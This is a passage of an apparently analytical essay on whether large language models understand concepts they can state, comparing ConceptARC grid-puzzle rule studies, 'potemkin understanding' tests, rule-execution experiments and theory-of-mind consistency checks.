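| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | 73.0% | |

Judged only by the grids it produces, o3 does slightly better than people when given text and very poorly when given images. The rules it states suggest that the grids overstate its ability with text and understate its ability with images.

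In one puzzle, the input is a strip of coloured squares and the answer is a single square in the colour from the middle of the strip. One person's rule was "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude, which was given the colours as numbers in text, wrote a rule that finds the least frequent values, sorts them, and returns the second smallest. On an invented strip, 2 5 8, each number occurs once, so Claude's rule returns 5, which is also the number in the middle. On 5 2 8, the rule would still return 5, but the right answer would be 2. A person looking at red, grey and light blue squares would not think to sort the colours by size.

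Claude's rule doesn't mention position, but it fitted all the demonstrations in the real puzzle and happened to give the right grid, so Claude got credit on a test about middles. The researchers called a rule like this "unintended" because it fits the demonstrations without using the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. They called rules that use that concept "intended" and rules that don't fit the demonstrations "incorrect". When annotators independently classified a sample of rules, each pair agreed on 85% of them on average.

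For the puzzles that o3 solved correctly from text, 73% of the rules it stated were intended, 21% were unintended and 6% were incorrect. The share of intended rules was 72% for Gemini and 80% for Claude. We can also calculate from the published percentages how often each model found the intended rule across all 480 puzzles, whether or not its grid was right. All these figures are for models with access to Python.

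| | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |

With text, accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did. Claude found it about as often as o3, although its accuracy was 21 points lower. Formatting errors also lowered Claude's accuracy. Without Python, its accuracy on text would have risen from 60% to 72.5% if the researchers had accepted grids with, for example, extra brackets or commas.

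When given images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so accuracy understates what they had worked out. They often got the size of the grid wrong or put a shape slightly out of place. The researchers judged that such visual errors affected 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules that people gave with a correct grid. Of the rest, 91% were intended. If none of the unclassified rules were intended, the figure would be 74%, about the same as for o3. The earlier study also didn't keep the rules of people who got the grid wrong. People's rules more often used words such as "object" and "shape", while the models' rules more often used "cell", "row" and "value", which is some evidence of a difference. But people might also have noticed numerical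 patterns if they had seen digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested this.

A model that states an unintended rule may still have the intended concept, because it may have found another pattern first. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 of the puzzles, the type of rule stayed the same in all three runs only a little over half the time. Across its four text settings, o3 found the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 puzzles. It could apparently use most of the concepts, but not reliably.

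The puzzles about overlapping shapes are more likely to show a missing concept. Of the models' text-based rules that fitted the demonstrations, 71% were unintended, and few mentioned depth. In one case, Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack by picking the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That worked for the demonstrations because the other shapes partly covered the bottom one, but it would fail on a stack with a naturally thin shape on top.

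### Definitions that models fail to apply

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can trust exams, even though they test only a few of the ways to use a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven) will give the wrong definition and write poems with the same mistake, so asking for the definition is enough to find it.

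To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal F_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is just large enough that

$$f\in\mathcal F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

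A person who gets the keystone questions right must have the right concept. This guarantee depends on $\mathcal F_h$, so it may not hold for a model. A model could answer every question in $S$ correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere in ways that no person would. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. They conclude that a test made for people is valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Strictly, it's enough that models have no misunderstandings that people lack.

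"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model had to define a concept, judge whether something was an example of it, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" is the error rate on the other three tasks when the definition was right.

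| Task | Published rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

For the first rate, the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1. They didn't rescale the other two rates.

These are high error rates for models that can define the concepts, but they vary in a way that suggests several causes. Gemini 2.0 failed every time it had to write an example of a game theory concept, but only 18% of the time for psychological biases. A game theory prompt might ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and exactly four outcomes that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone who fully understood Pareto optimality could still make a mistake in such a table. When the models judged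 examples instead of writing them, they did worst at deciding whether a Reddit post showed a given bias. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of three experts, and some of those cases may have been open to argument.

### The missing comparison with people

The claim that no person would make these mistakes needs evidence about people, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test any people on their tasks. They gave examples of errors that they thought people wouldn't make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises them for this and points out that students can memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. The post also objects that the doubling makes the results look worse, though it overcorrects by halving all three rates. Its author still expects that people would make fewer errors than the models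 did.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the point about memorised definitions. They also tried a stricter requirement, under which a model had to judge some examples correctly as well as give the definition to pass the keystone. Later performance was only modestly better under this requirement. But their standard for later performance was strict, since a model had to answer ten more questions without a mistake. A model that was right 95% of the time would manage this only about 60% of the time.

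People can know a rule without being able to use it well. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of chess, where someone may know how every piece moves but find it very hard to play out a few moves in their head. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) measured a related gap in 195 Americans, who solved school mathematics problems and judged other solutions. The gap between solving and judging was much smaller for people than for reasoning models, but people's judgements were close to chance when a solution left out part of the reasoning. So the models' gaps may well be unusually large, but a gap alone doesn't distinguish them from people.

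More unusually, a model can contradict itself. In one of the potemkin examples, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, writes a line that doesn't rhyme, and then answers correctly that it doesn't. The researchers measured this inconsistency by having models write examples and non-examples of each concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge what they had written. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its earlier answer 32% of the time, compared with only 1.5% for o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

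Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. That may be true of GPT-4o, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's failures. R1's answers were almost always consistent with each other, yet it got 52% of the editing tasks wrong. It could have had a consistent but mistaken idea of some concepts, or had the right idea and failed to make the edits.

They also used an automatic version of the test. A model that answered an exam question correctly then wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded answers to which it had deliberately added a mistake. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But this assumes that every error is conceptual. In their example, Claude correctly works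 out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejects the answer. Many people who know what a cousin is would get confused here too.

### The same pattern read in two ways

The two studies draw different conclusions when a model states a rule or definition correctly but fails to apply it. When a model states the intended rule but draws the wrong grid, Beger and colleagues say that accuracy underestimates its competence, which implies that the model has the concept but something prevents it from applying it. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model's understanding is an illusion if it defines a concept correctly but writes a bad example, which implies that it can give the definition without having the concept.

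There is some justification for reading the results differently, because a correct rule is much better evidence of a concept than a correct definition. A model could reproduce the definition of a haiku from countless web pages without being able to count syllables, but it has to work out the rule for a new grid puzzle from the demonstrations. The rule would be weaker evidence if the model had seen the puzzles in training, which is possible because ConceptARC has been public since 2023. Beger's group could also cite the models' misreading of the images as an obstacle.

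*CORE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could restate the rational root theorem, a standard result about the solutions of polynomial equations, but failed exercises on it. Restating the theorem is weak evidence of understanding, since it appears in many algebra textbooks. The failures are also weak evidence that GPT-4o lacks understanding, because the researchers looked only at exercises it had already got wrong.

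Van Duijn and colleagues suggest a view between these two, that a model may represent something correctly without that representation being connected to what it does. Similarly, CLIP encodes information about which colour goes with which object but leaves it largely unused. Both cases raise the same dispute about whether that connection is part of understanding.

### Letting something else apply the rule

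One way to tell the readings apart is to have a program apply the model's written rule to new cases. If the program succeeds, the rule was right and the model failed because it applied the rule incorrectly.

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with GPT-4. In one type of task, the model had to work out from 14 examples how to translate commands in a small invented language into sequences of actions. When GPT-4 translated new commands directly, it never got all of them right on any task. When it wrote grammar rules for a program to apply, its first set of rules worked perfectly on 46% of tasks. After GPT-4 saw which examples its rules had got wrong and revised them, this rose to 95% in the best setting. But when GPT-4 had to apply its successful rules itself, its score fell to almost zero.

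The program never saw the examples, so GPT-4 had clearly discovered the rules itself. It wasn't reciting them, because the language was invented. This is good evidence against the idea that a model that states a rule but fails to apply it has no understanding of that rule.

Qiu and colleagues' result is less helpful on the question of composition. To apply these rules, the program had to break each command into parts, translate the parts and combine the results in the right order, which is the ability critics say the models lack. GPT-4 could describe how to combine the parts of a sentence but couldn't reliably combine them, so the result is equally consistent with an inability to compose and a problem with execution. A newer model might do much better, especially one that reasons at length or writes its own code.

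The same method would also expose the shortcuts in the grid puzzles. A program that applied Claude's rule about the second smallest digit would fail if the colours were numbered in a different order. Beger's group ran a related test on a later model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". Its average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on a harder set. This suggests that the model relied partly on the digits, although grids of symbols may also be harder to read. Swapping the digits among the colours would be a cleaner test, because it would change the colours' numerical order without changing the format.

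### Taking away the difficulty

If a model fails because it misperceives the pictures, describing them in words should help. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had GPT-4o describe each grid in a set of small ARC puzzles separately, so that no description could reveal what the grids had in common. Adding these descriptions to the images raised its accuracy on the puzzles from 8% to 20%.

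They conclude that perception is the main obstacle and attribute about 80% of the failures in their experiments to it. But they blamed each failure on the first error, so their results don't show whether a model that misread a grid could have found the rule if it had read the grid correctly. Fixing the first error often uncovered another. In a sample of 50 puzzles, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but right answers rose by only 7 and reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13.

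ConceptARC's text version removes the visual difficulty more completely. Without Python, o3's accuracy was 77% on text and 6% on images, which is strong evidence that poor vision caused most of its failures with images. But the text version also makes the numerical shortcuts possible, so some of the improvement may come from those rather than from understanding the concepts.

Reminders can help too. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested models on short stories. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, correctly identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%.

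Each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 28.9% means that the model tended to choose the wrong answer, perhaps because it predicted what someone who knew all the facts would do. The reminder's main effect was to remove that tendency, and the model ended up only 13 points above chance. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the model had the concept but wasn't using it. Saxena and colleagues caution that recovery doesn't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that continued failure doesn't prove that it lacks the capacity.

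### Checking for consistency

A person with one concept of a haiku uses it to define, recognise and write haiku, so their mistakes in one task should match their mistakes in the others. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) applies this idea to mental states. It compares the actions GPT-4o predicts from someone's beliefs and desires with the beliefs and desires it infers from someone's actions. These predictions and inferences didn't fit together as they should if both came from a single model of the mind. The paper calls them "unrelated", but the reported result, that they failed to reach near-perfect agreement, doesn't support a claim that strong.

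Consistency tests need a baseline for how much a model's answers vary at random. On the grid puzzles, a model can give different kinds of rule for the same puzzle on different runs. If a model contradicts itself as often when it answers the same question twice as when it answers two different questions about a concept, we can't infer from the inconsistency whether it has separate ideas for separate tasks. High consistency doesn't prove understanding, as DeepSeek-R1's editing errors show. The most informative result would be a model that makes the same specific mistake on every task, like the person who thinks haiku have lines of five, eight and five syllables, because such a model would have a concept, though an incorrect one.

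The same comparison could work for a system that both writes and draws. A researcher could ask it who is on top when a horse rides an astronaut, then have it draw the scene. In a new conversation, the researcher could show it the drawing and ask who is on top there. If it answered both questions correctly but drew the astronaut on the horse, the language model would have understood the sentence and the failure would have occurred later. But if a separate network does the drawing, this would show only that one part of the system understands the sentence.
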